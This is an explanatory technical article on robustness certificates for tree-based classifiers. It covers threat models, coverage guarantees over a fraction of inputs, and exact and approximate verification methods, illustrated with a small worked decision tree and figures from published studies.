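# Robustness certificates for tree-based models that hold on only a fraction of inputs

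## What are tree ensembles, adversarial changes and robustness certificates?

A decision tree classifies an input with a sequence of threshold tests, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds a certain figure. A tree ensemble, commonly a random forest or gradient-boosted trees, combines many trees by adding their outputs or taking a vote. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to an input, up to a stated size called the radius, can alter the model's prediction for it. Such a proof cannot exist for every input if the model gives more than one answer. Some inputs will lie close to where the answer switches, and a small change to one of them can alter the prediction. A guarantee for the whole model is therefore stated as the fraction of inputs whose predictions are stable up to a given radius.

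Tree ensembles are used in many consequential decisions. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI’s impact on banking*, a newsletter article from the European Central Bank's supervisors, report that banks mainly use tree-based models for credit scoring and also use them heavily for fraud detection. They spoke to only 13 banks and warn against generalising. According to the slides behind that article, the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), people still make most credit decisions with support from the model, but banks sometimes fully automate decisions on small retail loans. In Britain, 118 financial firms answered the survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of the AI uses they reported, three times the share of the next most common type.

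The other large field of use is security, where the inputs come from people who want the model to fail. *EMBER2024* (2025), a benchmark for malware classifiers, comes with 14 boosted-tree models. Its malware detector catches 94.48% of malicious files at a false alarm rate of 1% on harmless files. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) calls tree ensembles the strongest and most widely used option for detecting network intrusions from traffic flow records.

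### From threshold tests to boxes

Each internal node of a tree compares one feature of the input with a fixed number, the split threshold. The input goes left if the feature is at most the threshold and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The running example is a small tree from *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) with two features, x₁ and x₂. The root tests whether x₁ is at most 10. The left child tests whether x₂ is at most 5, and the right child tests whether x₂ is at most 8. In both children, "yes" leads to the label +1 and "no" to −1.

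Take the input (12, 7), meaning x₁ = 12 and x₂ = 7. It fails the root test, goes right, passes the test against 8 and gets +1. The input (8, 6) goes left, fails the test against 5 and gets −1. Every other input ends in one of the same four leaves, so the tree amounts to a division of the plane into four boxes:

| x₁ | x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| at most 10 | at most 5 | +1 |
| at most 10 | above 5 | −1 |
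| above 10 | at most 8 | +1 |
| above 10 | above 8 | −1 |

The output is constant inside a box but can jump at an edge. The input (10, 6) gets −1 and (10.01, 6) gets +1, so changing one feature by 0.01 reverses the output. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) starts from the suspicion that these jumps make random forests fragile, since a tiny change to a single feature can send a sample down a different path. But some edges separate boxes with the same output. For example, (10, 3) and (10.01, 3) fall into different boxes and both get +1.

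A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, each trained on a different sample of the data, by majority vote or averaging. Gradient-boosted trees have a score in each leaf. The model adds up the scores of the leaves that an input reaches, and in a two-class problem the sign of the total gives the prediction. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) covers both kinds of model by taking the sign of a sum of leaf values.

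An ensemble's output is also constant within boxes, but the boxes are smaller than a single tree's because every threshold in every tree makes a cut. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses this to turn an infinite input space into a finite list of regions. The list grows quickly as trees are added. We can add two one-test trees to the running example. The first outputs −1 if x₁ is at most 9 and +1 otherwise, and the second outputs +1 if x₂ is at most 4 and −1 otherwise. There are now two thresholds on x₁ and three on x₂, which give 3 × 4 = 12 regions. The *EMBER2024* detector has 500 trees with up to 64 leaves each, so it can have up to 31,500 threshold tests.

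Because the trees vote, crossing a threshold in one tree may not change the forest's prediction. At (8, 6) all three trees give −1. Lowering x₂ to 5 changes the first tree to +1, but the other two outvote it. If x₁ also rises to 9.01, the second tree changes to +1 as well, and so does the forest's prediction. Whether a prediction holds therefore depends on which combinations of thresholds an input can cross together, which makes ensembles much harder to analyse than single trees.

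### What an attacker may change

An adversarial change is a deliberate, often very small alteration of an input, meant to make the model give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call the attempt an evasion attack and the altered input an adversarial example. They cite such attacks on malware detectors, intrusion detectors and financial models.

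Any guarantee against such changes needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what changes the attacker can make. It is usually defined by a distance and a radius r, the maximum distance allowed between the original input and the changed one. Three distances are common. The L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any one feature, so the attacker can change every feature by up to r at the same time, and the allowed inputs fill a box around the original. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance. The L0 distance is the number of features that differ, regardless of how much.

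The choice of distance matters even on the small tree. The tree labels the input (9, 9) as −1 and (10.01, 8) as +1. These inputs are 1.01 apart in L-infinity, about 1.42 in L2, and 2 in L0. An attacker who can change only one feature needs a much larger change at (9, 9), because no value of x₁ alone flips the label and x₂ has to fall by 4.

Realistic threat models add constraints from the application. Zaro's intrusion detectors use 82 features of a network flow, and the attacker may alter 42 of them, because an attacker controls what its own machine sends and when, but not how the victim's server replies. The changes are bounded in L-infinity on a standardised logarithmic scale, where a radius of 0.2 lets a typical feature roughly double and 0.5 lets it grow fivefold. Packet counts must stay whole numbers, and a minimum may not exceed the corresponding mean.

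Real attackers need not limit themselves to small numerical changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake pages that steal passwords), in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing minimal changes. A proof about small numerical changes need not cover edits like these.

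### Stable, robust, correct

Calzavara and colleagues distinguish stability from robustness. A model is stable at radius r on an input if its prediction is the same for every allowed change of size at most r. It is robust at radius r if it is stable at that radius and its prediction is correct. Terminology varies, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable neural networks, uses "robust" for what is here called "stable".

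In L-infinity distance, the running example tree is stable on (8, 6) at every radius below 1, but not at radius 1, where x₂ can reach 5 and pass the test "at most 5". On (12, 7), the tree is stable at radius 1, because x₂ still passes its test if it increases to 8, but it is not stable at any larger radius.

This arithmetic doesn't use the true labels, so a certificate can cover a wrong prediction. If (8, 6) actually belongs to class +1, the tree misclassifies it and makes the same wrong prediction throughout the square of radius 0.9 around it. As Brau and colleagues put it, a certificate for a confidently wrong prediction guarantees only that the model stays confidently wrong nearby. If a fraud detector missed a fraud, such a certificate would prove that it also misses slight variations of that fraud. Calzavara and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that always returns the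 same class, which is useless even though it is stable on every input.

Certifying that a prediction is correct would require the true label, which the operator doesn't have when the model makes the prediction. Labels are known for test data, so researchers can report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the chosen radius.

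### Why a failed attack is not a certificate

A verifier is a program that takes a model, an input and a radius, and either proves stability or returns "unknown". It is sound if it never reports an unstable input as stable, and only a sound verifier's proofs count as certificates. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Brau and colleagues call a verifier complete if it produces a counterexample, an allowed change that flips the prediction, whenever the model is unstable. A sound but incomplete verifier can return "unknown" on a stable input, but it never gives a false guarantee. Exact verification of tree ensembles is NP-complete in general, so people often use sound but incomplete verifiers on large models.

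Chen and colleagues define r* as the size of the smallest change that flips the prediction. An attack searches for a change that flips it, and the size of any such change is an upper bound on r*. A sound verifier gives a lower bound. At (8, 6), where r* is 1, an attack might find a flip at (10.5, 6), which shows that r* is at most 2.5, while a conservative verifier might prove only that the prediction is stable at radius 0.5. These two results leave open whether the prediction is stable at radius 1.5. An attack that finds no flip gives neither bound, because one may exist where it did not search.

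The input (9, 9) shows how that happens. Suppose an attack moves one feature at a time by up to 2 and keeps a move only if the score improves. Each single move leaves the label at −1, so the attack fails, although moving both features by 1.01 at once would have succeeded.

Trained models fail in the same way on a larger scale. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked an XGBoost model (a widely used form of boosted trees) that classifies phishing addresses. They measured its accuracy under attack, averaged over perturbations from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The average accuracy was 0.980 under an attack named ZOO, practically the same as on unperturbed data, but 0.362 under Square Attack, a random search guided by the model's scores. ZOO changes each feature slightly and measures how the output changes. The output is constant inside a box,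 so ZOO has no direction to follow, and ten times as many refinement steps did not help it.

Similar scores under two attacks are still weak evidence that a model is robust. On a dataset of network traffic, Rajhans and Khawarev's random forest scored 0.806 under ZOO and 0.844 under HopSkipJump, but 0.184 under Square Attack. These are single runs on 300 test inputs or fewer, so the decimals are unreliable, but they hardly affect gaps this large. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field, in which researchers publish a defence that survives weak attacks and stronger attacks then break it.

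Several attacks had little effect on the tree ensembles, but their searches might have missed joint changes, as in the (9, 9) example. Zaro therefore ran an exact search over the allowed box around each malicious flow, and counted a flow as certified only if the solver proved that no point in the box escaped detection. At radius 0.5, the random forest's certified detection rate was between 98.8% and 99.3%. The rate is a range because the solver left some flows undecided (49 across all runs), and these may or may not be safe.

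Boosted trees failed badly under attack in one study and were almost unaffected in the other. The studies used different data and different threat models. Rajhans and Khawarev let the attacker shift every feature, while Zaro allowed changes to only 42 of 82. Zaro guesses, but did not test, that many of the trees' splits use features the attacker can't change. If that is right, the certificates depend a good deal on the assumption about which features an attacker can change, and a deployer would want to check that assumption before relying on the percentages.

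Zaro also retrained the same kinds of model without one family of attacks and measured how much of that family they caught. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the random forest detected 76.2% on average and XGBoost 40.2%. A certificate around an old attack does not cover a new kind of attack, because the two differ by more than a small change.

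## What does a certificate over a fraction of inputs assert?

A certificate guarantees that a model's prediction is stable within one radius of one input. Someone deploying the model might want that stability at every input it will receive. Researchers call this global robustness, although *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of the term.

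### Why stability everywhere is impossible

The running example tree labels (8, 6) as −1 and (12, 7) as +1. On the straight line between them, the label switches at (10, 6.5), where x₁ = 10. The tree labels that point −1, but any increase in x₁, however small, changes the label to +1, so the tree is unstable there at every positive radius.

The same argument applies to any classifier with two labels if the input space is connected, meaning that a continuous path joins any two inputs. Along a path from an input with one label to an input with the other, the label must switch somewhere, and both labels occur within any distance of that point, however small. Better training can change where these points lie, but it can't eliminate them.

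Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove this for every non-constant classifier on real-valued features. Their example has one feature and five training points, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. The linear classifier they train gets all five right and switches class at about 0.6946. The nearest training point, 0.7, is about 0.0054 away, so the prediction is stable at every training point for any smaller radius. At the switching point, the prediction is not stable at any radius.

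They conclude that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". That follows only if "certified" means certified at every input. The proof that their classifier is stable at 0.7 for radius 0.005 is still correct, but stability at five points does not imply stability on the whole line.

With categorical features, every input is trivially stable if an attacker can change no feature at all (an L0 radius below 1). At an L0 radius of 1, a model that predicts more than one label cannot be stable on every input. Changing one feature at a time can turn any input into any other, and if their labels differ, at least one of those changes must flip the label.

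If z is a switching point, every input less than r away from z is unstable at radius r, because the attacker can reach both sides of the switch from it. How much this matters depends on how often inputs fall that close to a switching point. Suppose that in the one-feature example no inputs occur between 0.4 and 0.7. A classifier that switches at 0.55 is then stable at every radius below 0.15 on every input that occurs. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, call a distribution with such a gap between its classes strongly separable.

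### Coverage

The partial guarantee needs three ingredients: a model f, a radius r in a stated distance, and the distribution P from which unattacked inputs X come. The stable region S_r contains every input at which f is stable at radius r. Coverage, C(r), is the probability that X lies in S_r. A guarantee with uncovered share at most u is the statement

P(X ∈ S_r) ≥ 1 − u,

or, written out,

P(f(x′) = f(X) for every allowed x′ within distance r of X) ≥ 1 − u.

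For the small tree, we can compute coverage by hand. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 20, so that P is uniform over a square of area 400. The boundary between the labels is a step that runs along x₂ = 5 until x₁ = 10, then rises to x₂ = 8 and continues at that height. At radius 1 in L-infinity distance, the unstable inputs form a band around the step. The two horizontal parts of the band each have area 11 × 2 = 22, and the vertical part has area 2 × 5 = 10. The vertical part overlaps each horizontal part in a square of area 4. The band's area is therefore 22 + 22 + 10 − 8 = 46, so u(1) is 46/400, or 11.5%, and coverage is 88.5%.

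Suppose that x₂ only varies between 4 and 9. The populated area shrinks to 100 but still contains the whole band, so coverage falls to 54%, even though the tree and the radius are the same as before. A coverage figure therefore means little without a description of the inputs it refers to, and it can become false when those inputs change. Izza and Marques-Silva object to such guarantees on similar grounds, because people infer P from a tiny part of the feature space and an input that is unlikely under P can still occur.

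Chowdhury and Urner study the complement of the stable region, which they call the margin area, for both trained classifiers and the most accurate classifier possible. If the two classes meet where inputs are dense, even the most accurate classifier has many inputs near its boundary, and requiring more coverage can then reduce accuracy. In one distribution they construct, raising the radius slightly too far makes the most robust classifier and the most accurate one disagree on half of all inputs.

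### Chance picks the input, the attacker picks the change

In the guarantee, a clean input is first drawn at random from P, and then an attacker who can see that input and the model picks the worst allowed change. The probability applies only to the draw, so for any input in S_r the guarantee holds against every allowed change.

Reversing the order gives the weaker statement that, for every fixed change, most inputs keep their label. On the small tree with inputs spread over the full square, the most damaging single shift of size at most 1 raises x₁ by 1 and lowers x₂ by 1, which changes the label of 5.75% of inputs. It would be true to report that no single shift within this limit changes the label of more than 5.75% of inputs, but an attacker who chooses the shift separately for each input can change the label of 11.5%.

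If the shift in each feature is also random, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, an average of 2.8% of inputs change label and 97.2% keep theirs. The same tree, radius and distribution thus yield 88.5%, 94.25% and 97.2%, but only 88.5% is the share of inputs whose label an attacker cannot change within that radius.

### Five probabilities behind "99% robust"

The phrase "99% robust" can refer to at least five different probabilities, depending on what varies at random.

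| What is random | Example of a 99% claim |
|---|---|
| Which clean input arrives | 99% of loan applications are stable at radius 0.1. |
| Noise at one input | This application keeps its decision under 99% of random measurement errors. |
| The sample behind an estimate | The method used to estimate coverage gives a true lower bound for 99% of samples. |
| The noisy copies in randomized smoothing | For this application, at most 1% of draws lead to a false certificate. |
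| Training | 99% of training runs produce a model that meets the guarantee. |

Coverage and confidence level often appear together. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) check a sample of inputs with a procedure that decides local robustness, and derive a statement about the whole distribution. "Approximately" means that a share of inputs may be exceptions, and "probably" means that the statement may be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative. A claim of 95% coverage at 99.9% confidence leaves up to 5% of inputs without a guarantee. A larger sample can raise the confidence, but it doesn't make the model robust on more inputs.

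The word "confidence" doesn't always refer to sampling, however. *PROVEN* (2018) reports the size of input perturbation that it can certify with "99.99% confidence" when the perturbations are independent random variables. For one network that recognises handwritten digits, the average certified size rose from 0.0256 under worst-case analysis to 0.0370. The increase comes from assuming random noise instead of an adversary, not from any change in the network's robustness.

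Randomized smoothing also uses random noise, but to prove a worst-case result. The smoothed model returns the label that the original model gives most often when random noise is added to the input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use 2,000 noisy copies of each image, 50 to pick the label and 1,950 to estimate how often it occurs. At their noise level, a true frequency above 61% is enough to prove that no change of L2 size up to 0.14 can alter the smoothed prediction. The 61% is a threshold used in the proof, not the strength of the guarantee. The remaining risk is that the frequency estimated from the 1,950 copies is too high. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes smoothing as certifying a radius up to a failure probability that the user chooses.

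Taheri and Zamani (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker who tampers with the training data rather than with an input to a finished model. They model training as a random process, and their certificate gives the amount of tampering under which the trained model's accuracy stays above a threshold with a stated probability.

Training a random forest also involves random choices, which determine how the trees grow. Mahler (2026), in *Kernel of Partition Paths*, bounds how far a forest's measure of similarity between training inputs can differ from its average over infinitely many trees. For 500 trees and 1,000 training inputs, the bound is about 0.28 with 99% probability, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Mahler also derives a robust radius that involves no probability, but it certifies a linear model built on the forest's nodes,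 and it measures distance along paths through the trees. In the small tree, the root separates (10, 6) from (10.01, 6), so by that measure they are as far apart as two inputs can be. A deployer would therefore be badly misled by reading the radius as a change in income or packet size.

### Why noise robustness does not bound an attacker

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, regard global robustness as too strong to be practical and propose a weaker property for settings without an adversary. They call it probabilistic robustness, and later writers call it probabilistic Lipschitzness. Draw two inputs x and x′ independently from the input distribution, and keep the pair only if they lie within a distance δ of each other. The property holds if

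P(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k‖x − x′‖, given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The definition requires that, for nearly all pairs of close inputs, the outputs differ by at most k times as much as the inputs do. It applies only to numerical outputs, such as scores. A tree's score can jump between two almost identical inputs, so pairs on opposite sides of a jump tend to break this limit. If we treat the small tree's labels as −1 and +1 and set both k and δ to 1, every close pair with different labels breaks the limit. On the 20-by-20 square, about 97.1% of close pairs satisfy it.

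That is much higher than the tree's 88.5% coverage, because both members of the pair are random. An attacker draws only the starting point from P and chooses the second input. If an input has one dangerous neighbour among thousands of harmless ones, it hardly affects the average over pairs, but the attacker can still choose that neighbour.

For noise at a single input, the probability that a tree keeps its original label can be calculated exactly. *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (Schweimer and Scher, 2022) addresses errors such as those of a temperature sensor. The method computes the probability that the noisy input lands in each of the tree's boxes, then adds up the probabilities for the boxes with the original label.

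Suppose the noise on each feature of (8, 6) is normal with standard deviation 1. The noisy input keeps the label −1 if x₁ is at most 10 and x₂ is above 5, which has probability 0.977 × 0.841, or 82.2%. It also keeps the label if x₁ is above 10 and x₂ is above 8, which adds 0.05 percentage points. The prediction therefore stays the same with probability 82.3%.

For a forest, Schweimer and Scher use the boxes of the whole ensemble. Averaging the results of separate trees would give wrong answers, since two trees with the same survival rate can fail on different noise. These boxes soon become too numerous to handle. On images of digits reduced to 25 pixels, analyzing a forest of just five shallow trees took between 153 and 927 seconds per image. Considering only the boxes near the input cut this to between 1 and 99 seconds and lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

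How often a prediction survives noise varies widely between inputs. For a single tree that classifies iris flowers, the survival rate ranged from 56.7% to 99.99% across 15 test flowers under the assumed noise. An average over the test set would hide this variation.

Even an exact survival rate does not bound what a worst-case attacker can do. The label of the input (9, 9), for example, flips only if x₁ rises by more than 1 and x₂ falls by at least 1. If each feature receives independent uniform noise between −1.1 and 1.1, each change has probability 1/22, and both together have probability 1/484. The prediction therefore survives about 99.8% of noise draws, but an attacker who can move each feature by up to 1.1 can always flip it. If more features had to move together, the survival rate would be even closer to 100%, and the attacker would still succeed.

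The average survival rate over inputs does not determine coverage. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists such an average as "total statistical robustness". If the noise stays within the certified radius, every stable input survives with probability 1, so the average is at least as high as coverage and may be far higher. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for AI regulation, describes a tool that averages noise scores over sampled inputs to give each output category a "global robustness score". A score of 99% could mean that 99% of inputs always survive and the rest never do, or that every input survives 99% of the noise. In the second case, an attacker might be able to change the prediction on all of them, which would make coverage zero.

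### Recognising the covered inputs

A coverage guarantee can hold even if nobody can tell which inputs it covers. For the small tree at radius 1, we can identify covered inputs. For example, every input with x₁ at most 9 and x₂ above 6 is stable, and a program can check this with two comparisons. For ensembles, Calzavara and colleagues compute an explicit set of inputs that they prove lies inside the stable region, though it may omit some stable inputs. They then modify the model so that it gives its normal answer inside the set and abstains outside it.

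*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) uses abstention to define a form of global robustness that a useful model can satisfy. No two inputs within a distance r of each other may receive different labels, unless the model abstains on at least one of them. A model satisfies this definition if it answers only where its prediction has a certificate at radius r/2. If two such inputs lie within r of each other, their midpoint is within r/2 of both, so both must have the midpoint's label. The impossibility argument no longer applies, because a strip of abstentions now separates the labels. A model that always abstained would also satisfy the definition, so the definition is useful only together with a figure for how often the model answers.

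Suppose that an auditor runs a slow verifier on a random sample of loan applications and concludes that at least 95% of applications are stable. The bank has no verifier that it can run on new applications. It can expect at least 9,500 of the next 10,000 to be stable, but it cannot tell which. It therefore cannot decide only the stable ones automatically and send the rest to staff, nor can it tell any particular applicant that a small error in the form would have made no difference.

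The bank also cannot assume that the guarantee covers every kind of applicant. Coverage of 95% is a marginal guarantee, meaning an average over P, so a group that makes up 5% of applicants could be entirely uncovered. Similarly, if 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a fraud detector with 99% coverage might have no guarantee on any fraudulent transaction.

Some methods recognise covered inputs only approximately. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the smoothing certificate with a test that runs the model once instead of 1,950 times. They calibrate the test on unlabelled data so that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs both pass it and have a prediction that an attack has changed. The attacker may adapt the change to each input but doesn't know the random noise that the test will add. The bound is an average over possible calibration sets and inputs, so it may not hold for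 a particular calibration set, input, class or subgroup.

In the main image experiment, the error limit was 5%, and the test approved 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for the full certificate. The limit is a share of all images, including those the test rejects, so if every permitted error occurred, about 8.9% of approvals (5/56.1) would be wrong. The reported error was lower, at 2.29% of images, but a deployer who takes 5% as the chance that an approved prediction is wrong would underestimate the risk the guarantee allows.

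## How is a single prediction certified?

Most coverage figures combine checks of individual inputs. A verifier can check infinitely many allowed changes to an input because they lead to only finitely many combinations of leaf boxes.

### One tree: the nearest box with another label

For a single tree, Chen and colleagues compute the exact radius r*, the size of the smallest change that flips the prediction. For each leaf with a different label, the verifier computes how far each feature must move to enter that leaf's box. The largest of these moves is the L-infinity distance to the box, and r* is the smallest such distance over all these leaves.

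The running example tree labels the input (9, 9) as −1, and two of its leaves are labeled +1. The first leaf requires x₁ to be at most 10 and x₂ to be at most 5, so only x₂ must change. It must fall by 4, so the distance is 4. The second leaf requires x₁ to be above 10 and x₂ to be at most 8, so x₁ must rise by just over 1 and x₂ must fall by 1. The distance to this leaf is 1, which is the smaller of the two, so r* is 1. The prediction is still stable at radius 1 itself, because an attacker must raise x₁ by slightly more than 1 to reach the second leaf.

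Computation time grows linearly with the number of leaves, so even a very large tree is easy to certify. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that the same method works for the other common distances. Only the last step changes, where the verifier combines the changes to individual features. At (9, 9) the L2 radius is √2, or about 1.41, and the L0 radius is 1, because lowering x₂ alone is enough to change the prediction.

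### Why ensembles are hard

An ensemble's prediction depends on one leaf from each tree. A model with 500 trees of 64 leaves, the maximum size of the EMBER2024 malware detector, has 64⁵⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, a 904-digit number. Most combinations are impossible, for instance because they require a feature to be both below 4 and above 6. The verifier must determine whether any possible combination that the allowed changes to the input can reach flips the prediction.

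*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) proves that finding an input with a positive total is NP-complete. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into an ensemble. The task in 3-SAT is to choose truth values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true above 0.5, and each clause becomes a tree. If there are 13 clauses, each tree outputs −13 on the single path where its clause is false and +1 on all others. The total is then 13 if the input satisfies every clause, and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if it violates any. A positive total therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a method that was fast on every ensemble would also be fast on every such puzzle, which is possible only if P = NP.

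The proof concerns the worst case. Trained ensembles don't usually encode logic problems, and Kantchelian and colleagues also built an exact method that ran in acceptable time on the models they tried.

### Exact answers from integer programming

Their method turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a quantity under linear constraints while some variables may only be 0 or 1. For the running example tree, three such variables record the threshold tests: p₀ is 1 if x₁ is at most 10, p₁ is 1 if x₂ is at most 5, and p₂ is 1 if x₂ is at most 8. A number that is at most 5 is also at most 8, so p₁ ≤ p₂. Four more variables, l₁ to l₄, mark which leaf the input reaches, in the order left to right across the tree:

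l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1

l₁ + l₂ = p₀

l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂

l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄

A prediction of −1 flips only if the score l₁ − l₂ + l₃ − l₄ is positive. The solver searches for the solution closest to the original input, calculating the distance from the tests that have to change. For (8, 6), the closest solution makes all three tests true and sets l₁ to 1, at a distance of 1. In an ensemble, each tree adds its own leaf variables, and trees that use the same threshold share a test variable.

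An alternative is to write each tree as nested if-then-else expressions and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) does this to check whether models of earthquake ground movement obey physical rules. SMT solvers tend to be much slower than integer programming for verifying robustness, according to *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024).

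### Cliques of overlapping boxes

Chen and colleagues recast the problem as one about overlapping boxes. Take the three-tree forest from earlier at (8, 6), where all three trees give −1. Call the running example tree A, the tree that tests x₁ against 9 tree B, and the tree that tests x₂ against 4 tree C. Within radius 1.5, x₁ ranges from 6.5 to 9.5 and x₂ from 4.5 to 7.5, so four combinations of leaves are within reach:

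| Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (x₂ above 5) | −1 (x₁ at most 9) | −1 | −3 |
| −1 (x₂ above 5) | +1 (x₁ above 9) | −1 | −1 |
| +1 (x₂ at most 5) | −1 (x₁ at most 9) | −1 | −1 |
| +1 (x₂ at most 5) | +1 (x₁ above 9) | −1 | +1 |

The last total is positive, so the prediction is unstable at radius 1.5. At radius 1, x₁ cannot exceed 9, which removes both rows where tree B gives +1. The remaining totals are all negative, so the prediction is stable at radius 1.

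The general way to find such combinations is to draw a dot for each leaf within reach and join two dots if their boxes overlap. A set of dots that are all joined to one another is called a clique. Chen and colleagues prove that boxes which overlap in pairs also have a region common to all of them. Three discs, by contrast, can overlap in pairs without sharing a point. So if a clique has one leaf from every tree, some inputs land in all of those leaves, and the prediction is unstable exactly when the leaf values in one of these cliques add up to a total of the opposite sign.

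With K trees of n leaves each and d features, checking all cliques takes time of order nᴷ or (2Kn)ᵈ, whichever is smaller. For 500 trees of 64 leaves and two features, the second expression is about 4 billion, which a computer can manage. With the 82 features of Zaro's intrusion detectors, the number of steps is far too large to compute.

### A cheap bound, and when it is too pessimistic

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) gives a much faster check that ignores the overlaps. It adds up the values of the most damaging leaf within reach in each tree. If the total still has the original sign, no allowed change can flip the prediction. The running time grows only with the total number of leaves.

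The bound is sound, but it can combine leaves that no single input reaches. Suppose tree D outputs +1 if x₁ is at most 4 and −2 otherwise, and tree E outputs −2 if x₁ is at most 6 and +1 otherwise. At x₁ = 5 the total is −4. With a radius of 2, the attacker can lower x₁ to 3, where the total is 1 − 2 = −1, or raise it to 7, where the total is −2 + 1 = −1. The total stays negative over the whole range, so the prediction never changes. But the most damaging leaf of each tree is worth +1, so the bound is +2 and the verifier returns "unknown", even though one leaf needs x₁ at most 4 and the other needs x₁ above 6.

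Trees D and E are stumps, meaning trees with a single test. Andriushchenko and Hein compute the exact worst case for an ensemble of stumps by grouping them by feature and checking each interval between thresholds. In L-infinity distance the attacker can move every feature independently, so adding up the worst case for each feature gives the true worst case. This takes time of order T log T for T stumps. Deeper trees test several features on one path, so they can't be separated by feature in this way.

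For deeper trees, Chen and colleagues put the trees into small groups, usually of two to four, and list the cliques within each group exactly. Each group becomes one merged tree with its cliques as leaves, and the verifier adds up the worst cases of the merged trees. Merging D and E, for example, gives the correct answer of −1. The user can merge the groups again for a tighter bound, up to the exact answer, and can stop at any stage with a valid certificate. To find the largest radius it can prove, the verifier tries ten radii by repeated halving.

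Their 2019 timings on ordinary boosted trees compare this bound with the integer program:

| Dataset | Exact solver, per input | Clique bound, per input | Average proved radius ÷ average r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 0.99 |
| diabetes | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 0.86 |
| webspam | 47.2 s | 0.404 s | 0.66 |
| MNIST (digits) | 367 s | 5.14 s | 1.00 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 68 min | 1.29 s | 0.79 |

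The speed-up over the exact solver ranges from about 3 times on diabetes to 3,163 times on HIGGS. Chen and colleagues ran the exact solver on 50 inputs instead of 500 for MNIST and HIGGS because it was so slow, so those two ratios are rough. They also tried the standard shortcut of letting the integer program's 0-or-1 variables take fractional values. On MNIST, this took almost as long as the exact solution and proved an average radius of 0.003, while the true average was 0.011.

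A loose bound lowers the fraction of inputs that a deployer can certify. On webspam, the proved radius averages two thirds of the true one, so many inputs that are stable at a given radius may get no certificate at that radius.

### Splitting the box until the answer is clear

Abstract interpretation, a technique that software engineers use to prove properties of programs, runs the model on a whole set of inputs at once. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) applies it in a verifier called silva. Silva first computes the range of scores that each label could get within the box of allowed changes. If the lowest possible score of the original label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, the prediction is stable. If the ranges overlap, silva splits the box along the leaves of one tree and checks the pieces, then moves on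 to the next tree. If every input in a piece gets a label other than the original one, silva reports that piece as a set of counterexamples.

Threshold tests cut boxes into smaller boxes, so silva loses no information. Ranzato and Zanella prove that it always gives the right answer given enough time. The starting box doesn't have to surround a test input, so silva can also examine whole regions.

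A few inputs take silva much longer to decide than the rest. On data from electric motors, with changes of up to 1% per feature, silva decided 99.79% of the test inputs in under 30 seconds for a model of 25 boosted trees of depth 7. But 0.08% took more than five minutes, and the slowest took about 23 minutes. When there is a time limit, silva leaves such inputs undecided. Ranzato and Zanella report that, with a limit of one second per image, a forest of 50 trees of depth 25 is stable on 43.1% ± 1.5% of test digits when each pixel may change by one brightness level out of 255. The ±1.5% reflects undecided images, not sampling error. Silva certified 41.6% of the digits as stable and left another 3% undecided.

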